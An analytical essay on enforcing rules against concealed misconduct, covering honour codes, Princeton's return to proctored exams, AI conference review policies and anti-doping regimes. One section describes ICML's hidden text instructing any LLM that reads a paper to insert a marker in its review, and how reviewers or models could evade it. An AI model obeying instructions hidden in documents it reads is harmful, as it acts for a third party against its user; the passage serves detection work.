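Surveys suggest honour codes reduce cheating. In the early 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed about 6,000 students at 31 American colleges, and those at colleges with honour codes reported less cheating. But a code that makes cheating more shameful may also make it harder to admit. Suppose 40% of students cheat at each of two colleges. If 90% of the cheaters admit it at the college without a code and 60% at the college with one, the reported rates will be 36% and 24%, and the code will seem to have prevented a third of the cheating when it prevented none. The colleges in these surveys were also selective, and students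 who dislike cheating may prefer a college with a code.

Isley and colleagues' data on applications do not depend on self-reports. Applicants had to sign an attestation that they had not used generative AI, but in 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that the detector classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. The detector had flagged almost no essays before ChatGPT, so false positives can explain very little of this figure. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. The result is discouraging for anyone who relies on signatures, but it is not a fair test of an honour code, since applicants have no classmates to let down and do not yet belong to the institution. It also does not show how many would have used AI without the attestation, which experiments on pledges would have to test.

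Princeton University had one of the oldest honor codes. From 1893, students wrote on each exam that they had not violated it, and the faculty's rules forbade supervision. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) proposed ending that rule and explained why the system had stopped working. AI on a small device had made cheating easier to do and harder for other students to notice. Students had also come to fear that classmates would shame them on social media for reporting someone, so reports were often anonymous and the committee struggled to follow them up. The proposal concluded that if only students are in the room and they will not report, "there is no check against misconduct".

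Survey figures support this, though self-reports may be unreliable. *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (Shibu, 2026) reports that about 30% of Princeton seniors admitted to cheating. AI Directory puts the share who had seen cheating and not reported it at 44.6%.

*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that Princeton's faculty voted almost unanimously for supervised exams on 11 May 2026. In a student government survey, a majority of students favoured the change or were indifferent, while a sizeable minority thought that faculty and students should trust each other. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor quoted in AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*, said much of the demand came from students who felt they "could not enforce the honor code any longer".

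Princeton kept the pledge and the student committee. Supervisors do not intervene in the exam but note and report what they see, and the committee weighs their testimony like any other witness's. Jarrett and Gordin expected this to reduce both wrongful convictions and missed cases, since a panel with a neutral witness depends less on rumour. Stanford, which also has an honour code, has gone less far. According to its *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring*, it permits supervision of in-person exams from September 2026 but leaves the decision to departments and instructors.

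These decisions are better evidence about the duty to report than about the pledge. A pledge relies on the signer's conscience, if it works at all. The duty to report was the code's means of enforcement, and it depended on classmates seeing a breach and being willing to name the person responsible. Open-source projects that ban AI have never had even that, because nobody watches contributors work.

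### What supervised and oral exams cost

Supervision spares honest students from being judged by their prose style. None of the 80 innocent students in the earlier example would have faced an accusation if they had written their essays in an exam hall. But all 8,000 honest students would have had to sit the exam, so the university would replace a severe harm to a few people with a small burden on everyone.

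Supervised assessment places a substantial burden on some students. Scarfe and colleagues acknowledge that take-home exams are more inclusive of people with mental health conditions or responsibilities that make it hard to come to campus, though universities already made other arrangements for them before exams moved online. Stanford runs a testing centre for students with approved accommodations, and instructors who supervise exams have to coordinate with it. Oral exams can be hard for students who stammer or are working in a second language. They could therefore still disadvantage non-native writers, whose work the 2023 detectors often wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

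Oral exams also take a lot of staff time. Consider a course with 300 students, about the size of the larger modules at Reading, and suppose that marking a script takes 20 minutes:

| Assessment | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 100 hours of marking |
| Two-hour supervised exam, one supervisor per 50 students | 12 hours of supervision + 100 of marking = 112 hours |
| 20-minute oral exam with two examiners | 200 hours |
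| Take-home essay, plus a 20-minute oral for a random 10% | 100 + 20 = 120 hours |

On these assumptions, a written exam takes little more staff time than an essay, though it also needs rooms. Oral exams for everyone take twice as much staff time. A single pair of examiners working six hours a day would need about 17 days, so students examined last would have heard the questions from those examined first.

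The random oral exams work as a deterrent, so only a few students need to take one. If 10% of students are examined, and the exam exposes 80% of those who did not write their essay, a cheat's chance of exposure is 8%. That is four times the 2% assumed for a contributor to an open-source project, and a student who might fail a course has much more to lose than the contributor. But an oral exam, like a maintainer's questions about a patch, tests whether someone understands the work, not who produced it. Some lecturers would accept that, but not those who set the essay so that students would learn to write.

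Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, doubts that universities can follow each student's work closely except in small classes with stable relationships between teachers and students, as at Oxford and Cambridge. Large courses have to follow students' work through online platforms, which brings back the security problem. TEQSA's answer is to supervise less often but at well-chosen points. If a university replaces one secure assessment in each of a degree's 24 subjects with eight across the whole programme, it can spend three times as long on each without increasing the total time.

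Critics also object that exams reward the wrong things. Take-home papers became popular partly because they depend less on memory, and TEQSA warns that relying too much on exams may limit the assessment of complex abilities. Scarfe and colleagues reply that realism and supervision are separate questions. A pen-and-paper exam can test a realistic skill, while AI can easily complete many realistic assignments that students do at home. Their reply suits laboratory work and clinical skills, which an examiner can watch a student perform, but not a dissertation, because nobody can supervise a student for six months and an examiner can only ask about the work afterwards.

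Students who live far from campus have the fewest options. An oral exam by video would save them the journey, but the University of Sydney's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams among the assessments at risk from AI tools that already exist or soon will.

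## Research conferences: a hidden test and a required explanation

Peer reviewers, like students writing essays at home, work where nobody can watch them. Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, whose organisers send each submitted paper to several other researchers to review. Most of these reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and a chatbot can write a plausible review in a minute. In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbade many of their reviewers to use AI and hid a test in the papers to catch anyone who broke the rule. For 2027, the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) instead allow AI but require authors to explain their work on video.

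### Two rules for reviewers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers let authors and reviewers state which of two rules they wanted. The first banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The second allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

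For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban, and they had to be willing to review under it themselves. Of the reviewers asked in advance, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% would accept either. The organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who preferred limited use, although 486 people recruited later had no choice. About 63% of reviewers ended up under the ban, and nearly all of them had agreed to it.

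### What the test caught

The organisers added text to each paper instructing any LLM that read it to include a randomly chosen marker in any review it wrote. People would not normally see this text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that they found the marker in 795 reviews by 506 people who were under the ban, and that a person checked every case.

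They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Every ICML paper has to name a qualified "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return, and 398 of the 506 held that role. (The organisers had first written that all 506 did, and corrected this eight days later.)

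All of the 506 almost certainly used an LLM. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the test would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. A detector that judged writing style and made one mistake in every 1,000 human reviews would wrongly flag about 53. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, the research behind the test, that a random marker also doesn't lead to repeated accusations against the same innocent people, because the chance that someone writes it by accident doesn't depend on their style.

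### What the test missed

The organisers acknowledged that the test was easy to get around and might catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer copied an LLM's output more or less directly. In their trials, most models included the marker more than 80% of the time, so models leaving it out cannot be the main reason for the low count.

Two other measurements suggest much more AI use. After the reviews were in, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously. They also ran a sample of reviews through the detector Pangram.

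| Measure | Under the ban | Under the limited-use rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden marker | About 1.5% | About 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written (reviewers assigned to a rule at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey left out the people the test had caught. If its 22.5% figure holds for the rest of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, nearly 2,900 people broke the ban in all, and the test caught about one in six of them. The true fraction caught may be lower. Only a small minority of reviewers answered the survey, and 41% of those who did had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for the awards barely changed the result, but it can't correct for other differences between people who answer such surveys and people who don't.

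Pangram's figure probably overstates the breaches, because the ban allowed grammar checkers and Karr and colleagues found that Pangram often flags human writing that AI has polished. The share of reviewers who broke the ban is therefore uncertain, but at least 506 did.

### The estimate for ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, publishes its reviews. The company behind Pangram analysed them with a model that sorts texts into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews that year (*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi, 2025). As a check, the company also ran the model on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and the model classed none as fully AI-generated.

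Pangram sells AI detection and calls on conferences to adopt it, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. However, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses the same labels for all 75,800 reviews and reports validating them separately. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, so the 21% doesn't measure breaches of a ban. Having an LLM write the whole review could still violate ICLR's code of ethics.

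The ICLR figure is 14 times the 1.5% that ICML's hidden test flagged, but much of that gap may come from different rules and methods. ICLR's reviewers could use LLMs for some purposes, and Pangram looked for AI-like text regardless of how it was produced. ICML's organisers needed evidence strong enough to punish individuals, so they accepted that they would miss most LLM users.

### Whether the ban changed anything

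Nobody seems to have measured how a contribution ban affects AI use in open source, but Kim and colleagues measured how ICML's ban affected reviewers' AI use. They randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to limited use, all of whom were willing to work under either rule. They then compared reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The ban reduced the share of reviews with apparent AI involvement by about 13 percentage points, or a fifth (last row of the table).

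This is good evidence that a mostly unenforceable ban can change people's behaviour. It fits what reviewers said, since 61.7% of those who explained why they had not used an LLM cited the policy. Fear of being caught may have contributed, because the test was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The experiment compares a ban with limited permission, and a ban might reduce AI use more when compared with no rule at all.

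The ban made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. Kim and colleagues also moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors would accept limited use to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the limited-use rule were slightly longer.

That doesn't prove that AI use is harmless. Reviewers could have accepted the same number of papers under the two rules, but different ones. The two groups of reviewers also differed only modestly in how much they used AI, which makes an effect of AI hard to see. The comparison of reviewers is compatible with the limited-use rule raising scores by up to 0.07 points. If that increase came entirely from the extra 13% of reviews with AI involvement, AI would have raised the score of each by about half a point. Emi did find higher scores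 in AI-written reviews at ICLR and concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgement. But the scores could also be higher because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

Reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up a tool that saved time, according to 76.3% of those who used LLMs. Many who had used LLMs improperly blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. Compliance was also a problem under the limited-use rule, where 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use. Some respondents concluded that only a complete ban was defensible. Others thought unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

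### Whether the penalty was fair

The reviewers had accepted the rule, and ICML had warned beforehand that anyone who failed in their reviewing duties might have all their papers rejected. The penalty also has some logic, since authors get their paper reviewed on condition that one of them reviews properly, and these reviewers had not done so.

Rejecting these papers is harder to justify to co-authors. The conference had 76,159 authors and 24,661 papers, so papers had at least three authors on average. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, about 1,000 co-authors lost a submission because of someone else's review (counting anyone with two such papers twice). They may have helped choose the reviewer, but they could not watch the reviewer work. About 27% of ICML submissions succeed, so perhaps 130 of the 497 would have been accepted.

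The penalty also depended more on the reviewer's role than on what they had done. Someone with a single flagged review could lose a paper, while the 108 who were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission had no paper at stake. The organisers said they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the flagged reviews. *AI's latest casualty*, a commentary on the case, argues that the 51 heaviest users had probably let the LLM do the thinking as well as the writing. That is plausible, but the marker shows only that an LLM contributed to the text.

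Some of Kim and colleagues' survey respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. This would be fairer, because future co-authors could decide whether to work with an offender. ICML already collects the names of people who violate its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*.

*Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a *Nature* report reposted by Briefly, quotes a researcher who predicted that the penalties "will only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid options that ban AI. If so, fewer reviewers would be under the ban at the next conference to offer a choice. The organisers thanked reviewers who had written to admit the violation and accept the outcome.

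### How long a hidden test lasts

Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents praised the test but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. The organisers of NeurIPS, another AI conference, still used hidden text in 2026, and several reviewers objected publicly. One of them, the computer scientist Sören Auer, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on" (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). ICML's organisers, by contrast, had defended their penalties as a way to protect trust.

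Both concerns are reasonable, but a hidden test is fairer to honest reviewers than a style detector, because it almost never accuses them. However, it only works when people are careless. Each time organisers use one and publish the results, more people learn to look for it, so a fall in the number caught could mean that fewer people are cheating or that cheaters are being more careful.

Open-source maintainers would find the method harder to use. A conference sends a private document to a known reviewer, but anyone can inspect an open-source project's code and issues, so someone might soon find the hidden text.

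### STOC's alternative

Some organisers have stopped trying to keep AI out of papers. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited LLM-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). STOC's organisers also ask for disclosure but don't rely on it.

*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, by the programme committee, argues that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. After what it calls intense debates, it adopted these rules as an experiment:

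- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Reviewers see the authors' names, which STOC had hidden since 2023.
- The organisers post every submission publicly. This discourages unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers show a paper to an LLM without breaching confidentiality.
- At least one author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use LLMs and should say how they did.

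The day after the deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The limit did not prevent submissions from doubling. Like curl's limit of two open pull requests, it can't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting. Nobody can say how many papers STOC would have received without it. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines were earlier, when AI tools were weaker.

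The list also predates the 16 November deadline for videos. The organisers treat any paper without a video as withdrawn, so a later count could show how many authors the requirement deterred.

### What a video proves

STOC's video instructions require the speaker to be visible and to be an author. AI may help with the slides and the organisation of the talk, but may not present it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This is in tension with STOC's call for papers, which describes the written paper as "the primary object of review".

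The time it takes to make a video will deter few people, because a STOC paper, unlike a small patch, can help someone get an academic job. Suppose a paper is worth 200 hours of work to its author, and the video takes 4 hours for someone who understands the proof and 20 for someone who has to learn it first. Both will make the video. The requirement therefore works only if reviewers can tell a good explanation from a rehearsed one.

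A recording makes that difficult. The speaker can read a script that an LLM wrote, repeat a take until it sounds right and leave out whatever they don't understand. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), thinks an AI-written script would be easy to spot and that generating a whole fake video would cost too much for now. Both may change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a stricter test for AI companies. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to answer without AI. If they failed, development would stop until they fixed the problem.

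Still, an author who spends 20 hours learning to explain an AI-generated proof has not cheated STOC, since the committee wanted speakers who understand their results. Even by STOC's own standard, the video requirement has one gap, because only one author has to appear and the others may understand none of the proof.

The committee mainly intends to use the videos when it suspects that authors don't understand their paper. Watching all 1,665 once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each of the committee's 99 members. Live questions might be a better use of that time. If the committee questioned authors only about papers it was inclined to accept, say 300, and two members spent half an hour on each, this would take 300 hours of members' time.

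### What STOC's rules cost authors

Every author has to make a video, including those whose papers the committee will reject. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending about half a week on a good one in earlier years, when STOC asked for recorded conference talks. A plain Zoom recording is enough for the new videos, but even at 4 hours each, 1,665 of them would take more than 6,600 hours.

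Fortnow worries that judging papers by video will hurt non-native English speakers and increase unconscious bias. The risk of bias is greater now that reviewers also see authors' names. The five-paper limit might hurt students whose adviser works on many projects, because each paper counts towards every author's limit. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions to any rule.

STOC also suggests that every paper include a paragraph on how its authors used AI, even if they used none. Fortnow supports universal disclosure, but in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) he warns that once hiring committees use such statements to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A group of theory faculty has proposed that these committees instead consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them. The group suggests a "chalk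 talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. A department can manage this for a handful of finalists, and the audience can interrupt the speaker, which STOC's reviewers cannot do with a written explanation.

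## Anti-doping: testing, stored samples and anonymous surveys

ICML's hidden test caught far fewer reviewers than admitted to using AI in an anonymous survey. Anti-doping officials have faced a similar gap for decades. They test athletes without warning, keep samples for years and can ban offenders from nearly every organised sport, yet surveys suggest that they miss most athletes who dope.

### What athletes agree to

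The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules that most international federations and national agencies apply. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the basic procedure of earlier versions. For a leading athlete, it works like this:

1. The athlete accepts the rules as a condition of taking part in the sport.
2. Every three months, the athlete tells officials where they will sleep and train, and names a 60-minute slot each day when a tester can find them.
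3. A tester arrives without notice, at a competition or at the athlete's home, and collects a sample in two bottles, A and B.
4. A laboratory analyses the A sample. If it contains a prohibited substance, the athlete can have the B sample analysed as a check.
5. If the B sample confirms the result, or the athlete waives the check, the athlete has broken the rules. For a substance such as an anabolic steroid, the ban normally lasts four years.

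Under strict liability, officials do not have to show how a banned substance got into an athlete's body or that the athlete meant to take it. The athlete's degree of fault can shorten the ban, but it does not undo the violation.

Tests outside competitions matter because an athlete can take steroids while training and stop before the event. The International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many federations, collected 54.6% of its 44,400 samples out of competition in 2024 (ITA, 2025).

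Athletes can be punished for avoiding tests. Refusing a test is a violation, and so is any combination of three missed tests and faulty whereabouts reports within 12 months. A single missed test or faulty report does not bring a ban. UKAD's *UK Anti-Doping concludes 2025 testing programme with over 8,400 tests conducted* reports that the British agency confirmed ten missed tests or faulty reports in the last quarter of 2025, twice its number of adverse findings (samples containing a prohibited substance). The rule gives officials something they can prove about an athlete who hides, whereas a contributor can conceal AI use without missing any appointment.

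Officials can also prove doping without a positive test. They may use admissions, witnesses, documents or any other reliable evidence, though not lie detectors. They must prove the case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard is stricter than the balance of probabilities, which British and Australian universities use, but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the athlete refuses to appear and answer questions, the panel may count that against them.

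### Comparing athletes with themselves

Some kinds of doping leave little to find. An athlete who stores their own blood and puts it back before a race adds red cells but no foreign substance. Officials look for the effects of this kind of doping in the athlete biological passport, a record of measurements from many samples.

Suppose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, ranges from 13 to 17 grams per decilitre among male cyclists, and one cyclist's readings have stayed between 13.6 and 14.4 for three years. A reading of 16 would be ordinary for another cyclist but very unusual for him, especially if his share of young red cells had dropped, as it does when the body has more blood than it needs. A statistical model starts with the population's range and narrows it as the athlete's own results accumulate. If a result falls outside the athlete's range, experts consider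 whether illness, altitude or a faulty measurement could explain it before anyone brings a case.

The passport therefore avoids one fault of the essay detectors, which compare every student with the same standard of human writing. But an athlete who doped steadily from the first sample would have a false baseline. The passport also needs several samples per person, and ITA's testers collected an average of only 2.6 from each athlete they tested in 2024.

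### Testing old samples again

Laboratories can freeze part of a sample and analyse it again when they have better methods. Since 2015, officials have had ten years to bring a case. Anti-doping agencies have to choose which samples to keep. In 2024, Sport Ireland placed 108 samples in long-term storage, a quarter of the number it reviewed for athlete biological passports alone, according to its *Anti-Doping Annual Report 2024*.

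The largest demonstration of retesting came from the Beijing 2008 and London 2012 Olympics. Laboratories reanalysed stored samples for the International Olympic Committee and caught more than 100 athletes who had passed the first time, including dozens of medallists. Many had taken steroids, and laboratories had since learnt to detect the breakdown products of those drugs for much longer after use. The committee mainly retested higher-risk athletes and those likely to compete again, so the share of positive retests does not show how common doping was at either Games.

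Retesting also makes doping riskier, because a sample has to pass the tests of the next ten years as well as today's. If an athlete has a 5% chance of being caught at the time and, if not caught then, a 10% chance later, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The later penalty may hurt less, since a retired athlete loses a medal and a reputation but not a career. An honest athlete who finished fourth may also wait eight years for a bronze medal, by which time sponsors have lost interest.

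### What informants knew about Russia

No laboratory method would have exposed the Russian doping scheme, because the people running the laboratory were part of it. In a 2014 German television documentary, the runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, described systematic doping. In 2016, Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory, said that he and others had swapped athletes' urine for clean samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Richard McLaren, a lawyer whom WADA appointed to investigate, concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in the cover-up or benefited from it.

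Proving what each athlete had done was harder. In 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in doping cases, overturned the sanctions on 28 Russian athletes who had competed at Sochi because it found too little evidence against them individually. An informant can establish that a scheme existed without establishing who knew about it. Similarly, an estimate of AI use in a population can be right without identifying any users.

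WADA has responded by making it safer and more rewarding to talk. The Code makes it an offence to threaten or punish someone for reporting in good faith. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes several further changes:

- Anyone who admits a violation early and accepts the penalty can have the ban cut by 25%. Until now, this applied only to bans of four years or more.
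- Officials can suspend up to 15% of a ban in return for valuable information that falls short of the threshold for larger reductions. On a four-year ban, that is about seven months.
- Agencies no longer have to reveal their confidential sources to WADA when it investigates.

Reports through ITA's confidential tip line rose by 68% in 2024, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2024*. The rise may reflect more doping, greater trust or better publicity, and a count of tips does not show how many were useful.

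### How many athletes dope

Only 0.78% of samples worldwide produced adverse findings in 2024, the latest figure in the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) from AFLD, France's anti-doping agency. The rate was 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023 and 0.77% in 2022, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Not every adverse finding is a violation, because some of these athletes had medical permission to use the substance.

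To find out how many dopers the tests miss, researchers have to ask athletes, who have strong reasons to lie. Indirect questioning protects athletes by adding randomness to their answers. *Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports WADA-commissioned surveys that used this method in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

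Each athlete privately thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had themselves knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

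They could still work out the total. Let *p* be the chance that an athlete gets the doping question, π the share who have doped, and *q* the chance of a yes to the birthday question. Then

P(yes) = *p* × π + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

About two thirds of birthdays fall after the 10th, so *p* = 2/3, and about half fall before July, so *q* = 1/2. If 46% of athletes answer yes, then 0.46 = (2/3)π + 1/6, which gives π = 44%.

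The protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With the 1,203 athletes surveyed at the World Championships, the margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if everyone had honestly answered a direct question.

Ulrich and colleagues used an anonymous survey to estimate that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. After allowing for ways athletes might have misused the survey, they put the figures at at least 30% and 45%. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests at the two events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works. A test can detect a substance only while it is in the body, whereas the survey covered a year, so the two rates would differ even if every test worked perfectly.

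### The dispute over the estimates

The same research group had tried a second method at both events. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported the results eleven years later, and they were much lower than those from the first method. Andrea Petróczi helped to invent the second method and also co-authored the 2018 paper.

In this method, athletes read five statements and reported only how many were true. Four concerned birthdays, each true for about half of athletes, and the fifth was an admission of doping. If nobody had doped, the average count should have been 2, and any excess would be the share of athletes who had. But the average at the World Championships was 1.80, which implies an impossible doping rate of −20%. Many athletes must have reported too low a number, and the estimated doping rate depends on what one assumes about why they did.

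Petróczi and colleagues found that the data fitted best if about 32% of athletes at the World Championships had ignored the instructions and picked a low answer at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, assumed instead that athletes had left out some true statements, either deliberately or because they lost count. The first explanation fits the World Championships data better and the second fits the Pan-Arab data better. They lead to very different conclusions:

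| Athletes who had doped in the past year | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no method, published 2018 | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting method, if some athletes answered at random | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, if athletes missed true statements | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |

Athletes at the Pan-Arab Games also answered a question about dietary supplements, which they had little reason to hide, so their answers help to judge between the two methods. The yes-or-no method put supplement use at 70.1%, close to what other studies of elite athletes have found. The counting method, as Petróczi and colleagues analysed it, put it at 8.6%. They suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question, but they also report that about 37% of the athletes sampled for drug tests had listed supplements taken in the previous few days. An estimate of 8.6% for a whole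 year is hard to believe, which casts doubt on the 10.6% estimate for doping at the same event.

The higher figures also have a weakness, because an athlete who dislikes the doping question can answer the birthday question instead, undetected. Suppose 20% of athletes have doped, and half of those who should answer the doping question switch. Then 40% say yes ((1/3) × 0.20 + (2/3) × 0.50), and the formula gives an estimate of 35%. As more people switch, the estimate moves towards 50%, whatever the true rate.

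Switching alone cannot explain the Pan-Arab result, because it could not raise an estimate from below 50% to 57.1%. Another possible cause, according to Petróczi and colleagues, is that officials often enter 1 January as the date of birth when a birth went unrecorded. An athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday is sent to the birthday question, where the true answer is yes. Nobody knows how many athletes thought of someone with such a birthday, but if 10% did, a true rate of 20% would appear as about 30%.

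Petróczi and colleagues describe a later survey of British club athletes that found a similar gap, with the counting method giving 12.8% and the yes-or-no method 55.4%. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the methods. This is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 43.6%, but it gives little reason to think that tests catch most offenders.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate, putting doping prevalence at 14.1% among competitive athletes across several sports, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 21.1%. It pooled 34 studies, some of which covered competition well below world championship level. In the studies that measured compliance, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2022 reanalysis, so the estimate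 is not independent evidence in the dispute.

### Whether the regime deters

Sagoe and colleagues report that officials sanction 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes each year. If 14.1% of them dope, a doper's chance of being caught is just under 5% a year. The chance is somewhat lower for deliberate dopers, since some of those sanctioned took a substance by accident. Over an eight-year career, a doper would have roughly a two-in-three chance of never being caught.

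In the earlier model of concealment, this is a small *p* with a large *F*. A 5% chance of a four-year ban is an expected loss of about ten weeks of competition for each year of doping. The expected loss was about five weeks before the 2015 Code doubled the usual ban for deliberate doping from two years to four. An athlete who thinks they would win a medal with doping and remain unknown without it might accept either loss. No study seems to isolate the effect of the longer bans.

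The evidence on the passport is limited. Petróczi and colleagues cite estimates, based on blood samples from the World Championships, that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, when the passport was still new in athletics. Given the margins of error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 2, so the estimates don't show whether doping declined. They would also miss any athletes who had learnt to keep their blood values within their own normal range.

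A fall in positive doping tests is ambiguous, as is a fall in the number of reviewers caught by a hidden test. In weightlifting, a sport with a long history of doping, adverse findings dropped from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, according to the sport's federation (IWF, 2026). Testers tested more lifters in 2025 than in 2024 (1,150, up from 1,078). Lifters may have stopped doping, or they may have found drugs and doses that the tests miss.

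*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* surveyed athletes and found that admitted doping was no more common in sports that the US agency rates as high-risk than in others. The researchers suggest that heavier testing in the high-risk sports may have reduced doping there to the level in other sports. That is possible, but the ratings might be inaccurate, or athletes who face more tests might be more afraid to admit doping.

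### What clean athletes pay

WADA's own budget is $56.3 million (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). National agencies and federations pay separately for most of the testing. If collecting and analysing a sample costs $500, the 2023 samples cost about $144 million in total, or more than $60,000 per adverse finding.

Everyone in the testing pool loses privacy, whether or not they dope. They must tell officials where they sleep every night of the year, and the 2027 rules let agencies keep the records for ten years. When WADA consulted athletes about the ten-year period, 32% of those who replied had concerns, 43% had none and 25% were unsure. Athletes chose whether to reply, so these figures may not represent everyone the rule affects. WADA kept the rule because investigators increasingly use old location data.

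Strict liability also punishes people who did not cheat. A laboratory may correctly detect a banned substance that the athlete got from contaminated meat, a badly made supplement or another person's medicine. Because adverse findings are rare, even occasional contamination can account for a noticeable share of them. If one in 2,000 samples from athletes who had not doped contained such a trace, that would be about 144 of the roughly 2,300 adverse findings in 2023, or 6%.

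In its guide, WADA accepts that contamination is a "legitimate problem", but says many athletes who doped also use it as an excuse. Athletes could already receive a shorter ban, or just a reprimand, if they proved that a contaminated product was to blame. The 2027 Code extends this to other sources, such as intimate contact with someone who had taken the substance. It also allows the ban to fall from four years to two if athletes cannot identify the source but have reliable scientific evidence that the result does not fit deliberate use.

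Two years is still a long time for someone who, the evidence suggests, did not mean to dope. Officials accept this because they could rarely prove intent, so a rule that required proof would let most dopers go free. To protect the innocent, ICML's organisers made the opposite choice and let most offenders go.

The system's quality also depends on who applies it. In Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026), WADA's president said that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the new Code less than a month before it was due to start.

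### Why there is no drug test for code

A banned drug stays in the body for a while, and a laboratory can identify it without asking the athlete anything. A repository permanently keeps every accepted change, but it doesn't record how someone produced it. If two people produce the same ten lines, one by hand and the other with a model, no later analysis of those lines could show who used the model.

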